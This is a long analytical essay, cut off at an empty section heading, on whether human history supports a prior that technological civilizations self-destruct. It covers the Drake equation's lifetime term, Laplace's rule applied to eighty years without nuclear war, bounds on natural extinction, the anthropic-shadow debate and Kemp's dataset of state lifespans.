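# Does Human History Support a Prior That Technological Civilizations Self-Destruct?

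## The claim, its origin and the terms needed to test it

Astronomers, historians and philosophers have argued since the early Cold War over whether technological civilizations tend to destroy themselves. A technological civilization is a society able to alter or destroy its living conditions on a planetary scale, and humanity since about 1945 is the only known case. Self-destruction means extinction, or a collapse without recovery, caused by a civilization's own actions or inventions, so an asteroid impact does not count. People who expect self-destruction point to fallen empires, world wars and nuclear close calls, while doubters point out that humanity survived all of these and now numbers more than eight billion. Both groups treat history as evidence of how likely self-destruction is, and forecasters now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence.

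### Three claims that share a name

"Civilizations like ours destroy themselves" can mean that most technological civilizations in the galaxy destroy themselves, that humanity will probably destroy itself eventually, or that humanity runs a substantial risk of destroying itself in a given century.

A person can hold any one of these without the others. Someone who learned that nine in ten civilizations in the galaxy destroy themselves would still have to decide whether humanity is typical. A long-term forecast also depends on how the risk per century changes over time. At a constant 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving four centuries is about 48 percent, so self-destruction within 400 years is more likely than not. But if the risk starts at 1 in 6 this century and falls tenfold each century after that, the total risk over all future time is about 18 percent, and a person who finds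 the present century alarming should still expect humanity to survive.

### A number that astronomers needed

The thought that humans could die out at all is fairly young. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, an article that accompanies a podcast interview with the historian, dates the first serious thinking about it to the early 1700s. The claim about civilizations in general took its modern form much later, among people with a practical problem. In April 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, toward two nearby stars and listened for signals. The next year, as Gertz (2021), in *The Drake Equation at 60*, recounts, Drake helped organize a three-day meeting on the subject and jotted down an equation to give it an agenda:

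N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of civilizations in the galaxy that are sending detectable signals now. R\* is the number of suitable stars that form each year, f_p is the share of those stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. The next three factors are the share of habitable planets on which life appears, the share of those with life on which intelligence appears, and the share of those with intelligence on which interstellar communication appears. L is the average number of years a civilization keeps communicating. The equation works in the same way as for a stable population, where births per year times life expectancy gives the number of people alive.

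The American astronomer Carl Sagan, who attended the meeting, soon estimated the other terms. In *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, Sagan (1963) assumed that ten stars form each year, each with one habitable planet. He also assumed that life arises on all of these planets, intelligence on a tenth of them, and technical civilization on a tenth of the planets with intelligent life. These values give N = 0.1 × L, so the estimate of N depends on L. According to Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, three early writers reached this conclusion, namely Sagan, the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii and the German radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. L was uncertain by several powers of ten.

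None of them could measure L, for which Sagan wrote that there was "not even one known terrestrial example". He imagined two extremes, in which a civilization either destroys itself within a century of learning to communicate or learns to live with itself and lasts more than a hundred million years. He guessed that at least a few percent last, and settled on an average of ten million years, which implied a million civilizations in the galaxy. Even an L as long as this hopeful estimate would not refute the claim that most civilizations self-destruct. If 97 in 100 die within a century and the other three last 300 million years, the average is still about nine million years.

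Von Hoerner was more pessimistic. In a 1961 article, he estimated the average lifetime at about 6,500 years. He thought technical progress was driven by the struggle for domination, which leads to destruction, and the wish for an easy life, which leads to degeneration. Nobody observed the end of a technological civilization in the years that followed, but in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, von Hoerner (1973) used 100,000 years instead and called the figure "just a free guess".

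These guesses drew heavily on the arms race. Von Hoerner calculated that the world's nuclear bombs equaled ten tons of TNT per person. He then supposed that weapons systems become outdated about every seven years and that each changeover carries a 10 percent chance of war, which makes war more likely than peace after 46 years. The arithmetic is right, but the 10 percent is only an assumption. In the same paper, he fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population growth and found that, without some drastic change, the population would reach infinity in 2026; growth has since slowed. The historian Rebecca Charbonneau told the spaceflight site Supercluster that ideas such as the L factor were "just so of that particular moment", meaning the Cold War. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau 2024) describes the first US–Soviet conference on the search for alien intelligence,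 in 1971, where scientists spent an afternoon discussing whether AI would revolutionize the world or destroy it.

The short civilization lifetimes (L) in this literature began as guesses shaped by the fears of 1961. They may still be correct, but they are not evidence for those fears, so citing them as findings about civilizations is circular.

More recent work replaces the one guess with two smaller ones. Sotos, a physician, let E stand for the number of people or groups able to end civilization and P for the chance per year that a given one does so. The chance of lasting y years is then (1 − P) raised to the power E × y, and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 / (E × P) years. For nuclear weapons, Sotos set E at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, Sotos counted scientists with at least five publications on genetic techniques over eight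 years and found about 180,000. If each of them has a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilization, the median survival time is 39 years. At one in a hundred million, it is 390 years. Nobody knows P to within even a factor of a thousand, and publishing on genetics is a loose proxy for being able to build and release a germ that could end civilization.

L also has more than one meaning. Gertz gives two, the time a civilization spends transmitting and its whole life expectancy. Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, note that some writers put L for humanity at about 100 years, counting from the invention of radio, although people already depend less on radio than they did a few decades ago. Von Hoerner thought that civilizations might simply lose interest in technology. So a civilization can have a short L because it destroyed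 itself or because it switched from radio to cable.

We have not detected any other technological civilization, which could mean that they do not last or that they rarely arise. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, calculate that if the galaxy has a million Earth-like planets and every one produces a technological civilization, their average lifetime must be under about 5,000 years, or more than one would exist at a time. They call this an upper bound, not a prediction, and it assumes that intelligent life is common. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, replaced the usual single best guess for each factor in Drake's equation with the full range that science allows, which is enormous for the origin of life. They estimated a 52 percent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy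 before accounting for the lack of detections, and between 53 and 99.6 percent afterward, depending on which observations they counted. Accounting for it cut their median estimate for the share of planets with life by a factor of at least seven and perhaps 10^37, but cut their median for L, the average lifetime of a civilization, by a factor of only about two at most. They conclude that the lack of detections is "only very weak evidence" about whether humans will soon go extinct, though this would change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about life's origin to less than seven powers of ten. Self-destruction would also have to be almost universal to explain the lack of detections, since even a 99 percent rate would do little to explain it. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) proposes another explanation, that civilizations may advance so fast that their signals are detectable only briefly, however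 long they live.

### Prior, base rate and reference class

Astronomical observations don't help here, so the evidence has to come from human history, and using it requires three terms from forecasting. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict whether a new café will close within three years, and town records show that ten of forty earlier cafés closed that quickly. The reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster treats as comparable, here the forty cafés. The base rate is the frequency of the event within that set, here one in four. The prior is the probability the forecaster starts from before considering details of the new café, such as its coffee or its lease, and the base rate of 25 percent can serve as that prior.

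Suppose that five of the forty cafés were on the neighbor's own street and three of those five closed within three years. A forecaster who uses the street as the reference class starts from 60 percent. The prior has more than doubled, although the café and the records are the same. The cafés on the street resemble the neighbor's more closely, but five is a small sample, and no formula determines how to weigh closer resemblance against a larger number of cases.

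There is much less evidence for estimating how often technological civilizations destroy themselves. The only known one still exists, and its dangerous period began about 80 years ago. In discussing planets, von Hoerner noted that a single case gives an estimate of the average but no measure of its error, and that the case is biased because only creatures on a planet can ask how common planets are. For L, the lifetime of a technological civilization, he remarked that there was not even one case. A lifetime can be measured only after it ends, so humanity's survival so far sets a minimum for its own lifetime but no maximum.

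Even a complete record of human history would be weak evidence about other civilizations in the galaxy. *The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) calls humanity "both an essential and misleading data point". Scientists who look for alien technology warn one another against projecting human habits onto other species, and the paper points out that the warning applies equally to people who expect aliens to die out soon because they are pessimistic about humanity. That objection is hard to answer, and it leaves the claim about most civilizations with almost no support. History can help test only the two claims about humanity.

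### A ladder of outcomes

Because there is so little direct evidence about whether technological civilizations destroy themselves, people draw inferences from past societies that have ended. Whether those inferences are sound depends on what "ended" means.

| Outcome | What people lose | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of a state | A government | Most of the population and its skills |
| Regional collapse | Political order, population or complexity across a region | Survivors, successors, the rest of the world |
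| Global catastrophe | More than 10 percent of humanity within five years | Most of humanity |
| Unrecovered collapse | Advanced civilization, permanently | Some people |
| Extinction | Everyone | No people |

A civilization self-destructs only if people cause its extinction or a collapse from which it never recovers. Nearly all the historical evidence concerns states and regions.

Rahvar and Rouhani blur the distinction between the collapse of a state and human extinction. After listing possible causes of extinction, they write that many civilizations "have suffered such a fate", and name the western and eastern Roman Empires, the Maya and Easter Island. They add that in a connected world, the whole planet could go the same way. But millions of people speak Mayan languages today, and Constantinople survived as the Ottoman capital after the eastern empire fell. A list of a hundred fallen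 states and their lifespans is evidence about how long governments last, but it contains no extinctions.

To infer extinction from the collapse of a state, one must also explain why the collapse would spread everywhere and why the survivors could not rebuild. Global connection could plausibly spread a collapse, but it also lets unharmed regions send food and expertise, and the Roman and Maya cases cannot show which effect would be stronger. Wright and colleagues argue that humans could redevelop what they have developed once, even from scratch, though they grant that an earlier civilization may have used up the resources that were easy to reach. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) describes histories of collapse and recovery using the duty cycle, the share of its total lifespan that a civilization spends technologically active. A society that collapsed and recovered several times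 would count as several cases of collapse but not as a case of self-destruction.

Optimists make the same mistake in the opposite direction. The rebuilding after Rome fell shows that regional collapses leave survivors, but not that humanity would recover from any catastrophe, because the Romans had no weapon that could reach the people who rebuilt.

### Ord's estimates

The best-known modern version comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Ord's table, reproduced by Hear This Idea, puts the total risk from nature (asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars) at about 1 in 10,000 and the risk from human activity at about 1 in 6, more than 1,600 times as high. This is the claim about risk per century, and a person who accepts it should still expect humanity to survive the century. It also covers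 more than self-destruction, since Ord counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could include permanent oppression.

The two totals have very different support. Humans have survived natural hazards for some 300,000 years, which limits how large the natural risk can plausibly be. The human-made total is a personal judgment, and most of it comes from dangers other than those feared in 1961. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, and the risk from climate change at the same level. He puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, unforeseen human-made dangers at another 1 in 30, and AI that does not share human aims at 1 in 10. Those last three add up to 1 in 6. Historical evidence that ruled out any existential risk from nuclear war would therefore lower Ord's total by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

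## Turning a record of survival into a probability

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The 80 full calendar years since then, 1946 through 2025, are the longest record of people living with a weapon that could wreck civilization everywhere. Dividing zero wars by 80 years gives an annual risk of zero, which is implausibly low. The usual solution is a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed in the eighteenth century, which puts the risk for the next year at 1 in 82, or about 1.2%.

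### The rule of succession

The standard illustration is the sunrise. Someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last n mornings wants to know the chance that it will fail to rise tomorrow. Laplace's answer assumes that the sun has the same unknown chance p of failing to rise each morning, and that before the first morning, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

We can represent the yearly chance of nuclear war, p, by the position of a marker dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each year is a ball dropped at random on the same line, and a ball that lands to the left of the marker counts as a war. After 80 years without nuclear war, all 80 balls lie to the right of the marker. The marker and the balls make 81 points, which divide the line into 82 gaps. The next ball is equally likely to land in any of these gaps, because every point is placed at random,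 so the ball is equally likely to take any place in the left-to-right order. Only one gap is to the left of the marker, so the chance of nuclear war next year is 1/82, or about 1.2 percent.

Had s of the n balls landed on the left, s + 1 of the n + 2 gaps would lie to the left of the marker, so the general rule is (s + 1)/(n + 2). In symbols, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) weights each value of p by the chance it gave to the record, and the average of p under those weights is

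∫ p^(s+1) (1 − p)^(n−s) dp ÷ ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The effect is the same as adding one imaginary war and one imaginary quiet year to the record.

To look further ahead, a forecaster applies the rule year by year, adding each new quiet year to the record. The chance of another 100 years without nuclear war is 81/82 × 82/83 × … × 180/181, which simplifies to 81/181. The chance of at least one nuclear war in that time is therefore 100/181, or 55 percent. Holding the risk fixed at 1/82 a year would give 71 percent. The rule gives a lower figure because each further quiet year would lower the estimated risk.

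"Nuclear war" here means any use of a nuclear weapon in war, from one bomb on one ship to an exchange of thousands, so 55 percent is the chance of any such use, not of self-destruction. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the rule would give about a 1 in 1,800 chance of extinction from nuclear war over the century, but we can't estimate that fraction from the 80-year record.

### Choices that move the answer

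Laplace treated every value of p as equally plausible at the start, but other starting points are just as defensible. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. The formula then becomes (s + ½)/(n + 1), and 80 quiet years give a risk of 0.5/81, or about 0.6 percent a year, which is about half of what Laplace's prior gives for the same data.

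The estimate also depends on the length of a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 1 in 3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 10 in 21. Similarly, a forecaster who treats the years since 1945 as a single trial, roughly a century long, gets a 1 in 3 chance of nuclear war in the next century, instead of the 55 percent that yearly trials give.

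The gap comes from what each forecaster believed before the first observation. Applying Laplace's prior to a whole century assumes that, in 1945, there was a 50% chance of nuclear war within the century, while applying it to single years assumes only a 1 in 81 chance of reaching 2025 without a nuclear war. Few people in 1945 were that pessimistic, and a forecaster who uses the annual rule adopts this assumption without noticing.

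Sevilla and Erdil fix this by assuming that wars arrive at an unknown rate in continuous time, and by choosing a prior that stays the same whether time is measured in days or decades. After T quiet years, the chance of another t quiet years is then 1/(1 + t/T). After 80 quiet years, this gives a 56 percent chance of war in the next 100. That is close to the annual rule's result, because the formula is the limit of Laplace's rule as the trials become very short. The result no longer depends on an arbitrary unit of time, but the calculation still includes the imaginary war. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the result is a poor guide where there was good reason to expect a long wait.

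*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes that complaint. With no years on record the rule gives 1/2, so a forecaster using it would have put the chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first full year with two nuclear powers, at 50 percent. The essay proposes 1/(N + M + 2) instead, where N is the number of years without a nuclear war and 1/M is roughly the risk a sensible person would have assigned to the first year. That estimate could come from how often the two strongest states of an era have gone to all-out war. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a similar correction in forecasts of when AI will match human abilities.

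| Method, after 80 quiet years | Next year | Next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, yearly trials | 1.2% | 55% |
| Sevilla and Erdil's formula | 1.2% | 56% |
| Jeffreys' prior, yearly trials | 0.6% | 33% |
| Laplace, one century-long trial | – | 33% |
| Adjusted rule, M = 50 | 0.8% | 43% |
| Adjusted rule, M = 1,000 | 0.09% | 8% |

In the bottom row, a forecaster who thought in 1945 that the yearly risk was about 1 in 1,000 would, after 80 years of survival, think it was about 1 in 1,080. The new estimate comes almost entirely from what the forecaster assumed in 1945.

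The start date matters less, unless the record includes 1945. Counting from 1950 gives 76 years without a nuclear war and a risk of 1.3 percent. Including 1945, with Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event, gives 2/83, or 2.4 percent, about double. Sevilla and Erdil advise against including it. If a forecaster starts the record at a certain date because a war happened then, the record is bound to contain that war, so its presence is no evidence of how often wars happen.

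More data would shrink most of these disagreements. Sevilla and Erdil also estimated the chance that Chile would go about seven and a half years without an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. Using only the last three such earthquakes, their method gave 38 percent and a monthly version of Laplace's rule gave 24 percent. Using records back to 1906, with 14 earthquakes, their method gave 44 percent and a yearly version of Laplace's rule gave about 40 percent. There is no such record for nuclear war. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about existential hazards and noted that where evidence is sparse, the prior matters far more than in most of science.

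Laplace's rule also assumes that the trials are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the forecast. It therefore gives 1962, when the superpowers came close to war over Cuba, the same weight as 1995, because both years passed without nuclear war. A longer record would not fix this problem, which arises because conditions have changed from year to year. Since 1945, arsenals have grown and shrunk, more states have acquired nuclear weapons, and relations between those states have improved and worsened.

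Suppose the hazard rate, the chance of war in a year given none so far, was 0.1 percent for 70 years and then rose to 3 percent for the last ten. The chance of seeing no war in all 80 years would still be 69 percent. Laplace's rule would put next year's risk at 1.2 percent, when it was really 3 percent. If the hazard had fallen instead, the estimate would be too high. We have to study weapons and politics to learn of such a change, because a record without war looks the same in either case.

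### What eighty quiet years can rule out

A more modest way to use the record is to compare how probable 80 quiet years would be under two candidate risks. The chance is 0.999^80, or 92 percent, at a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and 0.98^80, or 20 percent, at 2 percent a year. The quiet record is 4.6 times as probable under the lower risk, so by Bayes' rule a forecaster should multiply the odds in its favor by 4.6. A forecaster who began at even odds should now be about 82 percent confident in the lower risk, while one who began at 10 to 1 for the higher risk should still prefer it by about 2 to 1.

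| Annual risk | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of war in 100 years at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.02% | almost 100% |

Survival is therefore evidence about the annual risk of nuclear war, but it is much better at ruling out high risks than at distinguishing between low ones. It almost rules out a 10 percent annual risk, so anyone in the 1950s who predicted nuclear war within a few years at those odds was almost certainly wrong about the odds. But the record is only 1.07 times as probable at an annual risk of 0.01 percent as at 0.1 percent, even though the higher figure implies nearly ten times the risk over a century. Someone who says that 80 years of peace between nuclear powers proves the danger is small and someone who says humanity has been lucky can each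 cite a row of the table that fits the record fairly well.

### The bound on natural extinction

The same method is far stronger with a longer record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied it to the survival of our species. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans lived about 195,000 years ago, so they took 200,000 years as a cautious figure. If all natural hazards together cause extinction at a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They then looked for the values of μ that would make surviving that long implausible.

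"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" compares each rate with a very low baseline of one extinction per 100 million years. At an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, surviving for 200,000 years is a tenth as probable as at the baseline. At 1 in 14,000, it is a millionth as probable. The yearly risk of natural extinction is therefore very probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Over a century, these bounds come to roughly 1 in 870 and 1 in 140. The true risk may be much lower. The bounds are based on how well each rate fits the record, so a reader who began with strong reasons to expect a high rate could still conclude that the risk is above them.

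An earlier starting point for humanity tightens the bounds. The looser bound falls to 1 in 137,000 if humanity began 315,000 years ago, the date of a fossil from Morocco, and to 1 in 870,000 if it began with the genus *Homo* two million years ago. Ord's later estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century is about 1 in a million per year, just under the 1 in 870,000 bound.

The bounds also agree with evidence that does not depend on human survival. Estimates of mammal extinction rates from fossils run up to about 1.8 per million species-years, well below the upper bounds for our species. Human-like species typically lasted 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps. Geologists count 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. Supervolcanoes fit less well, since one estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers at one every 17,000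 years. Yet our ancestors survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

The method works only for dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over the period, so it doesn't cover nuclear weapons, engineered germs or human-made climate change, none of which people faced 100,000 years ago. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say this themselves, and think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. For a danger that began in 1945, using 80 years in the formula instead of 200,000 raises the looser ceiling to about 3 percent a year and the strict one to about 16 percent. Both are roughly 2,500 times higher because the record is 2,500 times shorter.

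The bound is still somewhat useful for dangers that are partly natural and partly human-made, such as a natural disease that spreads by air travel. Anyone who puts the extinction risk from such a disease above 1 in 1,000 a year has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk at least 14-fold, and perhaps 870-fold.

### The anthropic shadow

So far we have treated survival as ordinary evidence. Some philosophers and astronomers object that it isn't, because if we hadn't survived, nobody would be around to record it. Discussing planets, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) write in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that observers always find themselves "in places lucky enough to have avoided destruction", however rare such places are. The bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record is called observer selection.

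Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to measure it, with a model that Ćirković had set out earlier in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the chance of some catastrophe in a given stretch of time, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Their example has P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. Picture 1,000 planets like Earth. A giant eruption strikes 500 of them, and life with observers comes through on 50. The other 500 have no eruption. That leaves 550 planets with someone to study the rocks, and on only 50 of those, 1 in 11, will they find an eruption in their past. The real chance was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. In general the factor is

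(1 − P + PQ)/Q

and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to kill everyone, historical estimates deserve no confidence at all. They named the region of unobservable disasters the anthropic shadow, and saw a possible trace of it in the list of known impact craters, where the very large ones are old.

They did not apply this to every hazard. The bias should be small for hazards with evidence from elsewhere, such as exploding stars, which astronomers can count in other galaxies. It should be worst for something like vacuum collapse, a speculative event that would destroy the Earth and much else. Physicists had argued that particle colliders were safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without harm. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this record would look the same however dangerous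 the collisions were. Tegmark and Bostrom had already avoided this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, so they derived a limit of one sterilizing event per billion years.

### The case against the shadow

Both sides accept the arithmetic of the 1,000 planets but disagree about what the inhabitants of one planet should infer. The critics have the stronger case on that question.

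Suppose the eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening on each of 1,000 high-risk planets and a 10 percent chance on each of 1,000 low-risk planets, and one planet in ten survives it. On average, 500 high-risk planets have no eruption and 50 survive one, while 900 low-risk planets have no eruption and 10 survive one. An observer who finds no trace of an eruption in the rocks of their own planet should therefore put the odds at 9 to 5 that it is low-risk, and one who finds a trace should put them at 5 to 1 that it is high-risk. An astronomer watching all 2,000 planets from a safe distance, including those that die, would see eruptions on 500 high-risk and 100 low-risk planets and reach the same odds in both cases. Including the dead planets doesn't change the odds because the chance of surviving an eruption is the same on both kinds of planet.

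Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, proves this for a record of any length. Survivors' histories contain fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But survivors are also rarer where the rate is high, so survival is itself evidence of a low rate, and the two effects cancel exactly. The factor of 5.5 includes only one of these effects. Thomas compares this omission to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

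A defender of the shadow can answer that only survivors could be looking at the record, so their survival should not count as evidence. The comparison then covers only inhabited planets. Of these, 500 of the 550 high-risk planets (91 percent) and 900 of the 910 low-risk planets (99 percent) show no eruption, so a record without eruptions favors low risk by only 1.09 to 1 instead of 1.8 to 1.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a thought experiment to test whether survival is evidence about risk. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and must play again with either the same gun or the other one. Players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive about one time in a thousand. If surviving the first round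 were no evidence about which gun the player held, the choice would make no difference. A commenter who had defended the anthropic shadow in a reply to the essay later retracted that defense.

Ordinary survivorship bias is real, but Thomas explains why applying it here is misleading. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their ages. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, the diet would look very good, because the sample was not selected for survival. In Thomas's thought experiment, Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on a Mars where nothing ever goes wrong. Only Jill could have seen a dead Earth. Yet both know the same geology, and it is hard to see why "I am Jack" should tell Jack anything more about volcanoes.

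The argument depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Philosophers have two leading rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who actually exists. Under the self-indication assumption, they should reason as if picked from everyone who might have existed, which favors hypotheses with larger populations. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies both rules to the Cold War. Suppose a cold war was equally likely beforehand to carry a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of extinction. Among surviving worlds, the odds are then 90 to 1 in favor of the lower risk. Both rules give that figure because all the surviving worlds in the example have equal populations.

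*Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the shadow can be defended only by assuming that there are a great many inhabited planets and then comparing ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. Nobody has a good definition of "the same point" for aliens. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue that we should use all the evidence we have, and show that the choice of comparison group makes no substantive difference as long as the group is large enough. This counts against any result that requires a very narrow group.

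This disagreement makes little difference to estimates of natural extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried about the anthropic shadow, so they tested their bounds with four models of how long a species needs before it can do science. In the simplest, that step comes by chance at a constant rate. Even if it normally took billions of years, the bounds moved by less than a factor of two, because in a dangerous world the few species that survived to do science would mostly have got there early and would see only a short past. The bounds failed only when science had to take almost exactly 200,000 years. They thought this implausible, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks the correction should have been zero. Applying the same reasoning to Tegmark and Bostrom's problem, Thomas finds that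 their indirect method weakened the bound by less than a factor of two. At 95 percent confidence, it put the average wait for a vacuum collapse above 2.5 billion years, while a bound based directly on survival gives 4.5 billion.

The doomsday argument also starts from observer selection, but it uses a person's place in history instead of the record of past disasters. A person alive today would be among a tiny early fraction of all humans if humanity is going to be enormous, but would not be unusual if it ends soon, so being alive now seems to be evidence for an early end. *Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) shows that the strength of this evidence depends heavily on the assumptions. If long-lived civilizations have a million times as many people as short-lived ones, the traditional argument reduces an even chance of a long future to one in a million. If there are many civilizations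 with different fates, and every fraction of long-lived ones is treated as equally plausible, the chance is 7 percent. Under the self-indication assumption the effect vanishes, but Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagree about whether to accept that assumption. Beard and colleagues rate doomsday arguments very low for rigor but allow that such arguments may help in forming a prior.

### Disasters that leave witnesses

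Even if the anthropic shadow is real, it barely affects what we can infer from 80 years without nuclear war. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and starve many more, but most such wars would leave large numbers of survivors who knew what had happened, so Q in the formula of Ćirković and colleagues would be close to 1. With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.999, the distortion factor is 1.0005. If Q is 0.9, meaning that one nuclear war in ten kills everyone, the factor is still only 1.06.

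*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* credits Michael Vassar with observing that if nuclear wars were common and usually survivable, many of the people who ever live would live after one, amid its traces. Finding no such traces is therefore direct evidence against survivable nuclear wars being common. The 4.6 to 1 ratio in favor of a low risk of nuclear war still stands, with the same limitations.

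The dispute matters more for inventions that could kill everyone, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system, because no history written by humans could contain an example. If the critics are right that survival counts as evidence, surviving 80 years with such an invention would favor a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction over a 2 percent risk by 4.6 to 1. If survival does not count, it would favor neither. For an invention ten years old, the critics' ratio is only 1.2 to 1, so the two sides would give almost the same forecast.

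## How often states and civilizations have collapsed, and what followed

No technological civilization has collapsed since 1945, but hundreds of states fell in the previous 5,000 years. Luke Kemp, who studies extreme risks at the University of Cambridge, has compiled what may be the largest list of them, and *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp 2025) draws on the lifespans of more than 440. Kemp argues that "Goliaths", his term for societies that a few people dominate through violence and control of resources, undermine themselves.

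*Goliath's Curse*, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, puts the average lifespan of states at 326 years, but that of the largest states at only 155. If the risk of ending is the same every year, these averages imply a 26 percent chance that a state will end within a century, and a 48 percent chance for one of the largest. Treating humanity as another large state might therefore suggest a prior of nearly 1 in 2 per century for the fall of a state, not for self-destruction.

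### What goes into the count

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists states from the first Egyptian dynasties, around 3100 BCE, to 2021. Kemp counts states because historians can date them more easily than societies or civilizations. He defines a state as a set of central institutions that extract resources from a territory's people by force and impose rules on them. To be included, a state had to control more than one city continuously and have institutions that could outlast a charismatic ruler. Kemp and an assistant compiled the list by merging several surveys of empires, an encyclopedia, a database of countries since 1815 and Seshat, a large databank of past societies.

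These rules exclude city-states and all societies without a state. Kemp also dropped 30 candidates because their dates or statehood were too uncertain. These include some of the most famous cases of collapse, such as the Maya, Rapa Nui (Easter Island), the Indus Valley civilization and Minoan Crete.

In the 2024 dataset, a state's end date marks a major change in its form, function or independence, as experts usually date it. Such changes include Rome's shift from republic to empire and a coup that replaces one Chinese dynasty with another, as well as the fall of Mycenaean Greece, which lost its government, writing, monumental buildings and much of its population. The dataset mostly does not separate true collapses from changes of ruler, though Kemp hopes to do so in a later version.

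Even the date when a state ended can be disputed. In the BBC article *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), Kemp asks when the eastern Roman Empire ended. It lost much of its territory to the Islamic caliphates in the seventh century, crusaders sacked its capital in 1204, and the Ottomans took the city in 1453. Depending on which event is treated as the end, the empire lasted roughly 250, 809 or 1,058 years from the division of the Roman Empire in 395. Where experts disagree, Kemp records the earliest and latest credible dates.

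Ordinary people barely appear in the evidence. Kemp is aware that 99.99 percent of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record, according to Peace Magazine's review *Goliath's Curse* (2026). Officials and aristocrats, who had the most to lose when a state fell, did most of the writing. In an essay for Aeon, Kemp gives the example of an inscription about Ankhtifi, a governor in Egypt around 2120 BCE, which describes people so hungry that they ate their children. Yet the tombs of ordinary Egyptians became richer and more common in that period, and Ankhtifi had a motive to exaggerate a crisis that he took credit for handling.

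Reports about the book also give different figures for how many states it covers, from about 300 to more than 440. The higher figure counts the full list. A lower figure, 324, comes from a statistical study limited to states from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, which appear to be a subset of that list.

*A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2024) puts the median lifespan of premodern societies at around 200 years, another common figure. This may be compatible with the average of 326 years, because a few very long-lived states raise an average much more than a median. If the yearly risk were constant, an average of 326 years would imply a median of about 226.

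### Whether states age

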